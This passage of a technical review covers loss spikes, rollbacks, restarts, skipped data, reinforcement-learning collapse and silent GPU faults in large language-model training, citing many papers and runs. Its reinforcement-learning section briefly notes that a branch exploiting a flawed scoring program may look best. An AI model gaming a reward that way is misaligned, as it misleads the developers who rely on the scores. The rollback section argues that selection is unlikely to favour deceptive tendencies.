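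In a real network, the curvature differs by direction, and exceeding the limit in one direction does not necessarily cause a spike. When Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer network with Adam, the largest curvature exceeded the limit at ten points, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found a similar pattern in a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Several curvatures were 5% to 14% above the limit, while the curvature along the actual step was right at the limit. Farid considers it an open question which mechanism causes the spikes in large runs.

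The curvature along the gradient might give an earlier warning than the size of the gradient, which gave K2-Horizon's engineers almost no warning. In a transformer with about ten million weights, Bai and colleagues' measure matched all seven spikes once they required it to stay above the limit for three steps in a row. But one of those three steps comes after the step being checked, so this version partly confirms a spike instead of predicting it. The calculation also takes a great deal of computing for models with many more than 200 million weights.

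### Large gradients inside the layers

During the backward pass, the gradient travels from the last layer to the first, and each layer can make it larger. Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, looked for conditions that keep this growth small. Every layer of a transformer contains two sub-layers, attention and a feed-forward network. The model adds the output of each sub-layer to its input, and the path that carries the input past the sub-layer is called the shortcut. For the feed-forward network, Takase and colleagues derive that the gradient can grow by a factor of at most about

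1 + Cσ₁σ₂/σₓ

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the network's two sets of weights, σₓ is the standard deviation of the values on the shortcut, and C increases with the width of the model. If each of 24 sub-layers multiplied the gradient by 1.5, the gradient would grow almost 17,000-fold. To prevent this, the weights in the sub-layers should be small and the values on the shortcut large.

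The usual starting weights satisfy only the condition on the sub-layers. They also give small values to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and the shortcut carries these small values through the early layers. If each embedding has d entries, the entries have a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), or about 0.013 when d is 2,500. Multiplying the embeddings by √d raises this to 0.63, and normalizing them instead, as BLOOM's extra layer did, raises it to about 1.

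Takase and colleagues tested both remedies on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion weights. The standard version of the larger model spiked several times early on and diverged at about step 13,000. The versions that met both conditions avoided spikes and could train at a higher learning rate.

The derivation assumes weights like those at the start of training, so it explains early spikes better than late ones. But the shortcut may shrink later in training. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* suggests that shrinking embeddings, together with unusually large values in the early layers, may have destabilized one of the institute's seven-billion-weight models.

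Ai2's next models complicate the advice about small sub-layers. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), an earlier OLMo model started its later layers with smaller weights, but the team switched to initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every layer. In a test designed to provoke spikes quickly, the new scheme produced no loss spikes, and the share of steps on which the size of the gradient was at least seven standard deviations from its recent average fell from 0.40% to 0.03%. BLOOM's engineers had found 0.02 far too large for their much wider model. The best initial standard deviation probably depends on the model's width and on where it normalizes its values.

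The earlier OLMo model also had gradients that grew slowly throughout the run, and spikes became more frequent as the gradients grew. The two don't always rise together. In the *K2-V2* run, the gradients kept growing until about halfway through, but spikes were most frequent in the first fifth.

### Growing logits and rounding errors

A logit is a raw score that the model converts into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Attention uses logits to weight each earlier token, and the final layer produces one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Because of the exponential, very large logits lead to extreme probabilities. QK-norm, which ended the spikes in Marin's run, limits the logits in attention. The logits in the final layer can grow for a different reason.

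*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) builds on earlier work that traced this growth to Adam. At every prediction, the gradients for the final layer's logits sum to zero, because the predicted probabilities and the target probabilities each sum to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the average of the output vectors, which are the weights that produce the logits. Adam divides each gradient by its own √v, which is smaller for rare tokens. Gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 with √v values of 0.1 and 0.05 become 1 and −2, which no longer cancel. Over many steps, the average logit can drift far from zero.

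This drift matters because GPUs round numbers. In exact arithmetic, adding the same number to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. In bf16, which most large runs use, neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart just above 1 but 0.5 apart near 100. Rounding two logits near 100 can therefore change the gap between them by up to 0.5, which changes the odds between those two tokens by a factor of up to 1.65.

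Chen and colleagues tested whether rounding matters in practice by training models that differed only in the precision of the final layer. Each model had 28 million weights and was trained on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the compute-optimal amount. Runs that used bf16 for everything in that layer failed first. Runs that stored the layer's weights in a 32-bit format but computed in bf16, the standard arrangement for large models, failed later. None of the five runs that used 32-bit numbers throughout the layer failed, even though their logits grew too. In the runs that failed, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the failure.

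Chen and colleagues call these failures "time-bomb spikes" because the loss looks healthy for most of the run and then rises without recovering. They prevented them in three other ways:

- A penalty called z-loss, introduced with PaLM, is added to the training loss and grows when the logits move far from zero.
- Centering subtracts the average output vector after every step.
- Training only the final layer with SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients but does not divide by √v, avoids most of the drift in the first place.

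All three kept the rounding error small, which suggests that they work for the same reason. Precision was the only difference between the original runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding can cause a failure. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to provoke instability. The peak rate of 0.1 in this experiment is 200 times the rate in Takase and colleagues' main tests.

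BLOOM's move to the less precise bf16 doesn't contradict this, because the difficulty with fp16 was its narrow range.

### Repeated text

Some spikes coincide with unusual training data. The OLMo team examined the batches where spikes occurred and found many passages that repeated a short sequence of tokens over and over. It then filtered out any document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeats 32 or more times. The training program also ignores such passages when it computes the loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports clearly fewer gradient spikes in runs with this second step than in runs without it, though some remained.

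The text alone did not determine whether a spike occurred. The same passage could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or in one data order but not after reshuffling. Passages that coincided with a spike also appeared in other batches without causing one.

Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, describe a similar problem in a coding model with 12 billion weights from the software company JetBrains. They traced two loss spikes at the very beginning of training to sequences with very little variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times, and removed all sequences with fewer than 82 different tokens. The two spikes may have been sudden drops, because a single repeated token is easy to predict and the report elsewhere lists such sequences as a source of periodic drops in the loss. Duplicate passages caused further dips, 16 in each phase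 of training, because the software had sorted them to the same position in each of 16 data files. The team found no measurable effect on training and left those duplicates in.

Chen and colleagues tested whether removing the data behind a spike solves the problem. They provoked short spikes in a model with 162 million weights. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier. This only delayed the problem, and more spikes soon followed. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses removed the large spikes, but the model learned less well overall.

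Chen and colleagues also looked at individual predictions during a spike. In the worst one, the text ended in "Command" and the next token was "ery", as in "Commandery". The model put nearly all its probability on "ible", which gave a loss of 610 for that one token, compared with about 10.8 for guessing at random. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss for the same target fell to 12.7. Nothing in the passage is obviously harmful, so a filter could hardly have caught it in advance.

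*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for MIST, a family of models with up to 1.8 billion weights trained on written descriptions of molecules. The researchers could not trace the loss spikes to particular data, and the loss did not recover by itself. They stopped the spikes by lowering β₂ and moving the normalization to the input of each sub-layer.

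The apparently conflicting results from OLMo 2 and from Chen and colleagues both make sense if a spike usually requires an unstable model and a batch that disturbs it. OLMo 2's filter removed one type of text from the whole run, so the model encountered fewer passages that could set off a spike. Chen and colleagues skipped individual batches when the model was already unstable, so another batch could soon set off the next spike. The same condition would also explain why PaLM's skipped batches caused no spikes when engineers used them again later, and why K2-Horizon's 7B and 32B models had such different records on the same data.

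MIST's spikes were probably of a different kind. They lasted until changes to the optimizer and the model's design ended them, so a persistent instability seems a more likely cause than a few bad examples. Descriptions of molecules may also contain fewer highly repetitive sequences than text from the web.

The studies disagree about normalization. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, short spikes disappeared in all five pairs of runs when the normalization layers had adjustable weights. The OLMo team compared layers with and without these weights and found no difference. Chen and colleagues' high learning rates may explain the disagreement, but neither group tested the other's setup.

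### Narrow and wide spikes

*Every FLOP Counts* separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect the model, from wide spikes, which last longer and can push benchmark scores down to nearly random levels. The Ling team attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state. Most published spikes are narrow. The loss recovered within a few steps after every spike in the COPUS experiments, and most of K2-Horizon's spikes were also short. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes models trained on text and biological sequences, reports several spikes that passed without intervention and left the validation loss about the same. The developers think batches with large gradients were the most likely cause, given how varied the data was, but they did not test this.

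How quickly the optimizer's v reacts may explain why some spikes are wider than others. If v reacts quickly, the updates shrink again almost at once, but if it reacts slowly, they can stay too large for dozens of steps. Time-bomb spikes don't fit this pattern, because their cause builds up over most of the run and the loss keeps rising unless something changes.

A spike's height is a poor guide to how serious it is, as Marin's tiny "Bad Spike" shows. Engineers also can't measure a spike's width until it is over, so they may have to decide whether to roll back before they know what kind it is. Bai and colleagues distinguish four kinds, from benign to catastrophic, and say there is still no reliable way to tell them apart.

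### Preventive designs in recent runs

Developers of large models usually combine several measures against spikes. Mellum 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialized parts of the network. The router produces its own logits, so the team applied z-loss to them and computed them in 32-bit precision.

| Measure | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| QK-norm | Limits attention logits | OLMo 2, Mellum 2, Marin 32B after its "Bad Spike" |
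| z-loss | Limits output or router logits | OLMo 2 (output), Mellum 2 (router) |
| β₂ of 0.95 | Lets v react faster | Mellum 2, in the layers that use Adam |
| Gradient clipping | Limits the size of the gradient | OPT-175B, Marin 32B, Mellum 2 |
| Normalized sub-layer outputs | Limits what each sub-layer adds to the shortcut | OLMo 2 |
| 32-bit arithmetic in selected parts | Reduces rounding errors | Mellum 2 (router and gradient sums) |
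| Filters for repetitive text | Removes possible triggers | OLMo 2, Mellum 2 |

Some measures have larger drawbacks than others. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision is slow and doubles the memory its logits need, while z-loss adds very little work. OLMo 2's starting weights made the model learn slightly more slowly at first, which the team offset by adjusting other settings. According to Chen and colleagues, Marin's 2026 recipe still includes z-loss, and leaving it out substantially worsened the results of test runs.

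Some developers report training without spikes, as Arcee did for its Trinity models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports no significant spikes in a model with about one billion weights that followed the OLMo 2 recipe. Neither result shows which measure prevented spikes, and a model that small is an easy case, since the OLMo team found that spikes became more frequent as models grew. Spike-free training is not yet the norm. All six models in *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, had spikes.

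## What a restart, a rollback or skipped data changes

No preventive design is fully reliable, so engineers still have to resume runs from checkpoints. How much a resumed run differs from an uninterrupted one depends on both unplanned changes, such as a different number of GPUs, and changes the engineers make deliberately.

### Restarts and the order of addition

A plain restart should change nothing, but even with a complete checkpoint and the same batches, the results can differ in their last digits. Computers round after every addition, so a sum depends on the order of its terms.

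Between 256 and 512, for example, bf16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, exactly halfway between two of them, and the usual rounding rule turns it back into 256. Therefore:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

K2-Horizon and Mellum 2 summed their gradients in a 32-bit format. The same discrepancy first appears at 16,777,216 in that format, so the errors are far smaller, but the order of addition still affects the result.

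A GPU splits a long sum into parts and computes them in parallel. For some operations it adds the parts in the order they finish, which can vary between attempts. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a remedy in which each processor inside the GPU writes to its own buffer and the software adds the buffers in a fixed order. A single device usually repeats its own results, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but different GPU models may split the same sum differently, and successive generations of Nvidia's matrix units handle intermediate results differently. Changing the number of GPUs also changes how the cluster groups the gradients before adding them.

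*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls a computation deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Determinism is enough for a restart on an identical cluster, but moving to other chips requires reproducibility. A fixed order of addition does not guarantee reproducibility, because chips differ in other ways. Some round once when computing a × b + c, while others round twice. Some replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero. Random-number generators on different chips also produce different numbers from the same seed.

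Donaghy and colleagues enforced a single convention for each of these cases and computed every random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. An outsider can recompute any training step of their 1.6-billion-weight model on one ordinary machine and get bit-for-bit identical results.

Rewriting GPU programs so that they always add in the same order helps make training exactly repeatable, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed from doing so. It also names DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model with a training system that is deterministic from end to end, so the slowdown has not kept all large developers from trying.

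Engineers have to compare the weights to confirm that a resume was exact, because two runs can have the same loss curve but different weights. *ZOCheck* (2026) hashed all the weights after every step, producing a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. A fine-tuning run with three deliberate failures matched an uninterrupted run bit for bit. An exact resume was easier here than in pre-training on thousands of GPUs, because the fine-tuning method estimates gradients without a backward pass and its basic version keeps no running averages.

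When K2-Horizon's training was restarted repeatedly from the same checkpoint, not every attempt spiked at step 199,538, so the restarts were probably not exact replays. The monitoring program's automatic retries depended on this variation, because they repeated a failed stretch with the same data and settings and could only help if the result differed.

Moving to a different type of chip can change much more than the last digits. The Ling team switched its training between several types and first checked that the basic operations matched, but *Every FLOP Counts* reports that the loss still converged differently after the move. The team also had to align the attention, feed-forward and routing code, and it warns that tiny discrepancies can compound over many steps. But it also found errors in communication between chips and in the router's gradients, so its experience is good evidence that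 a move can introduce mistakes and weaker evidence that rounding alone can shift the loss.

Sometimes only a measurement changes. About halfway through training, Mellum 2 moved from 32 machines to 16 with the same batch size, and its load-balancing loss dropped noticeably. This loss penalizes sending too many tokens to the same few experts, which are specialized parts of the network. The software computed the loss from a running count, which it reset after each step. With half as many machines, each one processed more small portions of the batch per step, so the count came closer to the true distribution before the reset. Kojic and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour had not changed and that the shift did not materially affect training. Without a record of the move, a later reader of the curve could easily think the model had become better at distributing tokens among experts.

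### Restoring the data position

Losing track of the position in the data is a more serious error than rounding. Suppose a run is meant to pass through its data once, crashes halfway, and resumes with a fresh shuffle of the whole collection. By the end, about a quarter of the passages will have appeared twice and another quarter not at all. The training loss would probably look normal, because the text is still the same kind.

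Changing the number of GPUs has subtler effects. The software that prepares the data cuts long documents into pieces, packs short ones together, and keeps buffers for shuffling and mixing sources. Its next output depends on what those buffers already hold. In many systems each worker program has its own buffers, so changing the number of workers changes how passages are grouped, without producing an error message.

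*Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model of about one billion weights. When training resumed on different numbers of GPUs with a standard data loader, the loss curves differed. With the paper's own loader, hashes confirmed that every run received the same batches, and the curves overlapped. Rounding must still have varied with the number of GPUs, so in this test the order of the data affected the curves much more visibly than the order of addition.

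Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem by turning the data into one numbered sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long, before dividing it among workers. With R workers, numbered from zero, window m goes to worker m mod R. Window 13 goes to worker 1 if there are four workers and to worker 5 if there are eight, but it belongs to the same batch either way. The checkpoint records how many documents the run has taken from each source, how many passes it has made, the state of the random-number generator that mixes the sources, and the unfinished window.

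Published reports of large runs rarely, if ever, describe accidentally repeating or dropping data when a run resumed. This is only weak evidence that such accidents are rare, since an error that leaves the loss looking normal may go unnoticed. As a precaution, the Ling team checked individual samples for duplicates during training, because its mid-run changes to the data mixture could have brought back text the model had already seen.

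### Rollback as selection

A rollback returns the weights to an earlier checkpoint, so the discarded updates have no direct effect on the final model. If the software also restores the data position, the cluster processes some batches twice, but the final model has learned from them only once. The decision to reject the discarded updates still affects the result, because engineers who keep trying until a continuation has an acceptable loss are selecting one of several possible models.

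The effect of this selection has a limit. Suppose a share a of all continuations from a checkpoint avoids a spike, a share q has some other property, and a share s of the continuations with that property avoids a spike. Among accepted continuations, the property then occurs with a share of

q × s / a

If the property is unrelated to spikes, s equals a and the share remains q. If the property always goes with a smooth loss, s is 1 and the share rises to its maximum, q/a. Near step 199,538 in the K2-Horizon run, one of six attempts got through, so a is roughly 1/6. Retrying until one succeeded could have made a property at most about six times as common, for example raising its probability from one in a thousand to six in a thousand.

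These factors can multiply over many rollbacks, so the limit is of little use for a run with 40 of them. But rollbacks would favour a property in this way only if it were repeatedly linked to spikes. Technical features such as smaller logits might be, but it is hard to see why a tendency to deceive users would be, especially since the loss is an average over all the training text. If some behaviour raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average would rise by 0.00001, far too little to trigger K2-Horizon's monitor.

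For the same reason, choosing between branches by loss does not protect abilities that the loss does not reflect. In the last stage of mid-training, the largest K2-Horizon model's scores on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MBPP, a programming test, dropped sharply and recovered by the next checkpoint. According to *K2-Horizon*, neither drop came with a noticeable change in training loss. Choosing between branches by such scores would favour different models from choosing by loss.

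A longer rollback also gives a run more steps in which to diverge from its earlier course. From step 199,500, the K2-Horizon run had only 38 steps before it reached the recurring spike. The rollback to step 196,000 gave it more than 3,500 steps and got it past that point.

The deepest rollback in K2-Horizon's 7B run discarded 22,124 of 1.1 million steps, or 2.0% of the run. That share understates how far back the model itself went, because the optimizer, AdamW, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its usual form, it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηw, where η is the learning rate and w is the weight decay setting. With this model's values of 0.0003 and 0.06, the factor is 0.999982, so after 22,124 steps 67% of an earlier update's contribution remains. Well into the run, the discarded updates would therefore have carried about a third of the combined weighting of all past updates.

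The replay presumably restored most of what the model had learned there, especially if it used the same text. Another 500,000 steps would shrink the direct contribution of either version to about 0.01% of its original size. An indirect influence would remain, because every later update depended on weights that the replay helped shape.

### Skipped text

Google's engineers reportedly skipped 200 to 500 batches for each loss spike when training PaLM. Doing the same with K2-Horizon's largest model would skip 6.7 to 16.8 billion tokens per spike, or about 0.04% to 0.11% of its pre-training text.

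If the data is well shuffled, the skipped batches are close to a random sample, so the model misses a little of each kind of data. It can still learn a widely repeated fact from other batches, but it is never trained on a document that appeared only in the skipped ones. With a poor shuffle, the skipped data can be more concentrated. Marin's faulty shuffle sometimes kept neighbouring items together, so skipping a few hundred batches could have removed a large part of one dataset.

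Selecting text by its loss is not random, even when the data is well shuffled. High-loss passages may be garbage, but they may also be difficult or in a rare language. When the Ling team adjusted its data mixture, it removed samples on which the loss failed to decrease. *Every FLOP Counts* presents this as a way to raise data quality. It probably does remove noise, but it could also remove hard material that a model needs more time to learn.

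Ling's rule of returning skipped samples to later batches avoids most of this problem, because the model still trains on all the text. If the spike persists, the software also lowers the learning rate for the affected step. The rule suits spikes caused by an unlucky combination of text and model state, since the model will have changed by the time a sample returns and the sample will appear alongside different ones. It is less suitable for a passage that is harmful in itself, because that passage will return in a later batch.

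The Ling team reports a smoother training loss with this method. It also reports no wide spikes in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but it used other measures there too, so that result doesn't show how much the retry rule contributed. In Chen and colleagues' test on a small model, skipping alone only delayed the next spike. Ling's engineers also found that faulty chips can cause spikes, in which case a rule that permanently discards text would remove data that didn't cause the problem.

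### Changed settings

Lowering the learning rate before resuming makes each later update smaller, so text after the change moves the weights less. With AdamW, old updates also fade more slowly. At the 7B model's learning rate, an update shrinks by half in about 38,500 steps. At half that rate, it would take about 77,000.

Tighter gradient clipping mainly affects unusual batches. Since Adam's updates hardly depend on the overall size of the gradients, clipping matters when it shrinks some gradients but not others. In K2-Horizon's largest run, a clipping limit of 1.0 affected about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. A much lower limit, like the 0.2 that Marin adopted, can affect many more batches. If nearly every gradient exceeds the limit, all batches have about the same influence, however surprising their text is.

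Discarding the optimizer state usually has a shorter effect. With K2-Horizon's β₂ of 0.95, both running averages build up again within a few dozen steps, while a β₂ of 0.999 would require thousands. When the team discarded the optimizer state between the two phases of its largest run, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second phase. The team had changed the data mixture at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from discarding the state.

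### Continuing with fewer chips

A cluster can also keep training while part of it is down. In elastic training, it drops the group of chips containing the failed one and continues with a smaller batch until the group returns. Each step then uses less text, so its gradient is noisier, but the remaining chips still share one version of the weights.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, gives up that single version. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. A central program, the syncer, treats the changes in the copies as gradients and uses them to update a shared model. The model is split into 24 pieces, and the syncer updates each piece once every 24 steps. It can continue when only one learner has reported. A failed learner is left out of the merge, and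 its weights and optimizer state are out of date when it returns.

The DeepMind team tested this on a model with five billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. It simulated the failures of much larger clusters by removing chips at random and shrinking the real batch to match. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

| Method | Simulated chips | Useful share of cluster time | Average text score | Average vision score |
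|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic | No failures | 100% | 70.1 | 58.7 |
| Elastic | 1.2 million | 58% | 69.7 | 59.4 |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | No failures | 100% | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Decoupled, 8 learners | 1.2 million | 88% | 69.8 | 58.6 |

The averages are nearly the same. Individual scores vary more, but without a clear pattern. On MMMU, a test with images, elastic training scored 33.9 with no failures, 32.4 with some and 36.2 with the most. The team attributes similar differences in another model to noise. So benchmark scores can stay about the same despite constant interruptions, at least at this size. Useful time also increases, but *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a summary for a general audience, makes the gain look larger by comparing 88% with 27%, the figure for a cluster that can't continue with fewer chips.

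However, the rules for merging greatly affect the result. In a smaller test with learners of different speeds, the average vision score was 25.7 when the syncer merged as soon as any one learner was ready, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight. When it waited briefly for others after the first was ready, the score was 37.0. All three versions used the same kind of model and the same amount of data, so the difference came from how the syncer combined the learners' work.

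Asynchronous training also makes it harder to resume a run exactly. Which learners take part in a merge depends on how fast they ran and when their messages arrived, so a complete checkpoint and the same data are no longer enough to repeat the run. The DeepMind system can log the order of these events so that engineers can replay them exactly.

### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, many models go through reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model thus generates its own training data, and a run that goes back to an earlier checkpoint usually generates different attempts from there. Each update on those attempts changes what the model generates next.

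Rounding matters more in RL than in training on fixed text, because one different token near the start can change the rest of an answer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior* cites measurements on a seven-billion-weight model running in bf16. Changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation altered its accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of its answers by thousands of tokens. The measurements are from a finished model, but RL also trains on answers that a model generates.

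One group of machines often generates the attempts while another updates the weights. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes RobustRL, a system in which the generating machines keep working while the part that trains the model recovers from a failure. This saves time, but if training returns to an earlier checkpoint, some attempts waiting to be used may come from a version of the model that the rollback erased. Unless the software discards them, they can influence the final model, a problem that pre-training doesn't have.

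RL runs also have their own kinds of failure. The most common, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), is collapse, in which the model stops exploring and settles on a narrow range of behaviour. One sign is a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In a typical case, entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05 and the model gives identical answers to the same task. If all answers to a task get the same score, training has no basis for encouraging one over another. Entropy collapsed in the smallest K2-Horizon model when the team trained it on mathematics alone from a late checkpoint. The team then alternated between mathematics and coding.

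*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that a coding model with 30 billion weights collapsed during training. Over 29 logged steps, its average training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050, and its reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Between steps 17 and 25, it went from nine turns per task to one, so it was barely attempting the tasks. The developers ruled out task setup failures as the cause but could not determine whether a fault in recording the model's outputs had contributed.

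Rollbacks can rescue such runs. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent, built on a nine-billion-weight model, that searches for information over dozens of steps. When entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped improving, its developers return to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restore the optimizer state, lower the learning rate and add a stronger bonus for varied output. The main run resumed this way from step 20 and ended at step 25.

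Those five steps, which include 2,560 new attempts at tasks, are a fifth of the reported run, ten times the share that K2-Horizon's 7B model repeated in its deepest rollback. The developers note that "step 25" leaves out the work on the discarded branch, which they have not added up. The score after the rescue is also hard to compare with earlier ones, because the final test allowed the agent up to 75 turns. With a limit of 50, the same checkpoint scored 35.7% on the full benchmark instead of 42.3% on the validation test.

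How far back a rollback goes can matter. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) started a new round of RL from checkpoints at steps 50 and 105 of runs that were gradually collapsing. In one pair of checkpoints, the later one had far lower entropy but still recovered, reaching 14.2% accuracy on a coding benchmark compared with 14.6% from the earlier one. In the most severely collapsed case, accuracy briefly reached 13.9% and then fell to 12.9%, while training from the earlier checkpoint peaked at 14.3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that a collapse can become too severe for further training to repair.

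Choosing a branch by its reward or entropy selects directly for behaviour, unlike choosing by pre-training loss. If the scoring program has a flaw, the branch that exploits it may look best. Loss is not a safe substitute, though. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studied world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. Validation loss kept improving while performance collapsed, and in one comparison the run with the worst loss late in training performed best by far. One seed collapsed on an older GPU model but not on a newer one, although the paper could not identify which difference between the two runs was responsible.

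## Silent hardware faults: origin, frequency and detection

Unlike a loss spike or a collapsing reward, a wrong number returned by a chip is usually invisible to engineers, so estimates of how often such errors occur depend heavily on how operators look for them.

### How a chip gets a sum wrong

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage and computes by passing these voltages through chains of tiny switches. At each clock tick, it stores whatever value has reached the end of each chain. A manufacturing defect can hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1, which causes an error only when a calculation needs the other value. Another kind of defect makes a chain slightly too slow, so the chip sometimes stores a bit before the right value has arrived. Heat and low voltage can slow the switches further, and the voltage dips when many parts of the chip start working at once. A chip with this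 second defect can therefore work perfectly under a light load and make errors under a heavy one. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, earlier research identified marginal timing as the main source of silent corruption in CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

Chips also wear out. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Only 25% of the confirmed faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. The vendor's analysis suggests that prolonged intensive computing gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Once a GPU starts making errors, it usually makes more of them over time.

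Cosmic rays can cause a one-off error in a healthy chip, but Lei, Zheng and colleagues found no such case among the faults they confirmed at ByteDance (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026). They could reproduce every confirmed fault on the same GPU. One GPU with a memory fault passed all its tests after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

A GPU with a permanent defect can produce errors only intermittently. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a defective GPU, and only one run gave a different result. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times with the same input. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. These errors occurred only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When Zheng and colleagues replayed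 the workloads that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs failed on every replay, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million.

Whether a faulty GPU gives wrong results can also depend on the number format. Four of the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied made errors in matrix multiplication, but all four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats, so a test in those formats would have missed the faults. The researchers suspect that circuits for more precise numbers fail more often because they are larger. Four GPUs are a small sample, however, and Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which a single matrix unit failed at 16-bit multiplication while other circuits beside it computed the same products correctly.

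*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, written mostly by Nvidia researchers, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and fixed single wires at 0 or 1 to see what wrong numbers resulted. Of 600 million wrong values, 51% were zero and 48% were other ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1.01% were infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0), the values that software checks usually look for.

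Such checks could still catch more than 1% of faults. The simulation produced about 25,000 silent corruptions, with an average of 24,000 wrong values each, so a single fault could produce a few NaNs among thousands of ordinary wrong numbers. But many faults may produce no NaNs, and a program that looks only for NaNs would never detect those faults.

### Why error-correcting memory does not catch it

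Server memory stores extra check bits with every value and compares them with the value when a program reads it back. The usual error-correcting code (ECC) can repair one flipped bit and detect two, in which case the program stops. But the check bits only show whether a value has changed since it was stored. If a faulty circuit adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with the correct check bits for 5, so ECC doesn't detect the error.

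*The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023) describes a machine at the AI company Adept that computed wrong numbers during training while its ECC counters showed nothing unusual. Zheng and colleagues also found no connection between ECC counts and silent corruption, and the defective GPUs had normal temperatures and clock speeds. Silent corruption can still occur in memory, though. On one GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, a bit in a stored value flipped between the forward and backward passes without triggering ECC.

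### How often silent corruption occurs

The early evidence came from CPUs. Meta described its faulty processors in 2021, including the one that computed a size of zero for non-empty files. Google's engineers published *Cores that don't count* the same year, and Alibaba published a study of its own CPUs in 2023. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports that 72% to 98% of bit-flip errors in Alibaba's data affected a single bit, compared with less than 40% in the GPU simulation. Experiments that flip one random bit may therefore imitate a faulty GPU poorly.

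The first figures on how often silent corruption affects large training runs were rough. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Google's Gemini team that it could affect training every one to two weeks. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions (1.4%) in its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent corruption. That count is a minimum because it includes only faults that stopped the run.

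Lei and colleagues looked for faults that did not stop training. Their system, AEGIS, checked computations during 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's production runs and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss.

The two records are easier to compare per GPU-hour. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs ran for at most 21 million GPU-hours in 54 days. The last column below scales each rate to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

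| Record | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | Days between incidents on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, interruptions only | 6 | 3.5 million | 15 |
| Lei and colleagues, all confirmed | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 |
| Lei and colleagues, visible failures only | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 |
| Lei and colleagues, first half | 13 | 1.3 million | 6 |
| Lei and colleagues, second half | 5 | 3.5 million | 15 |

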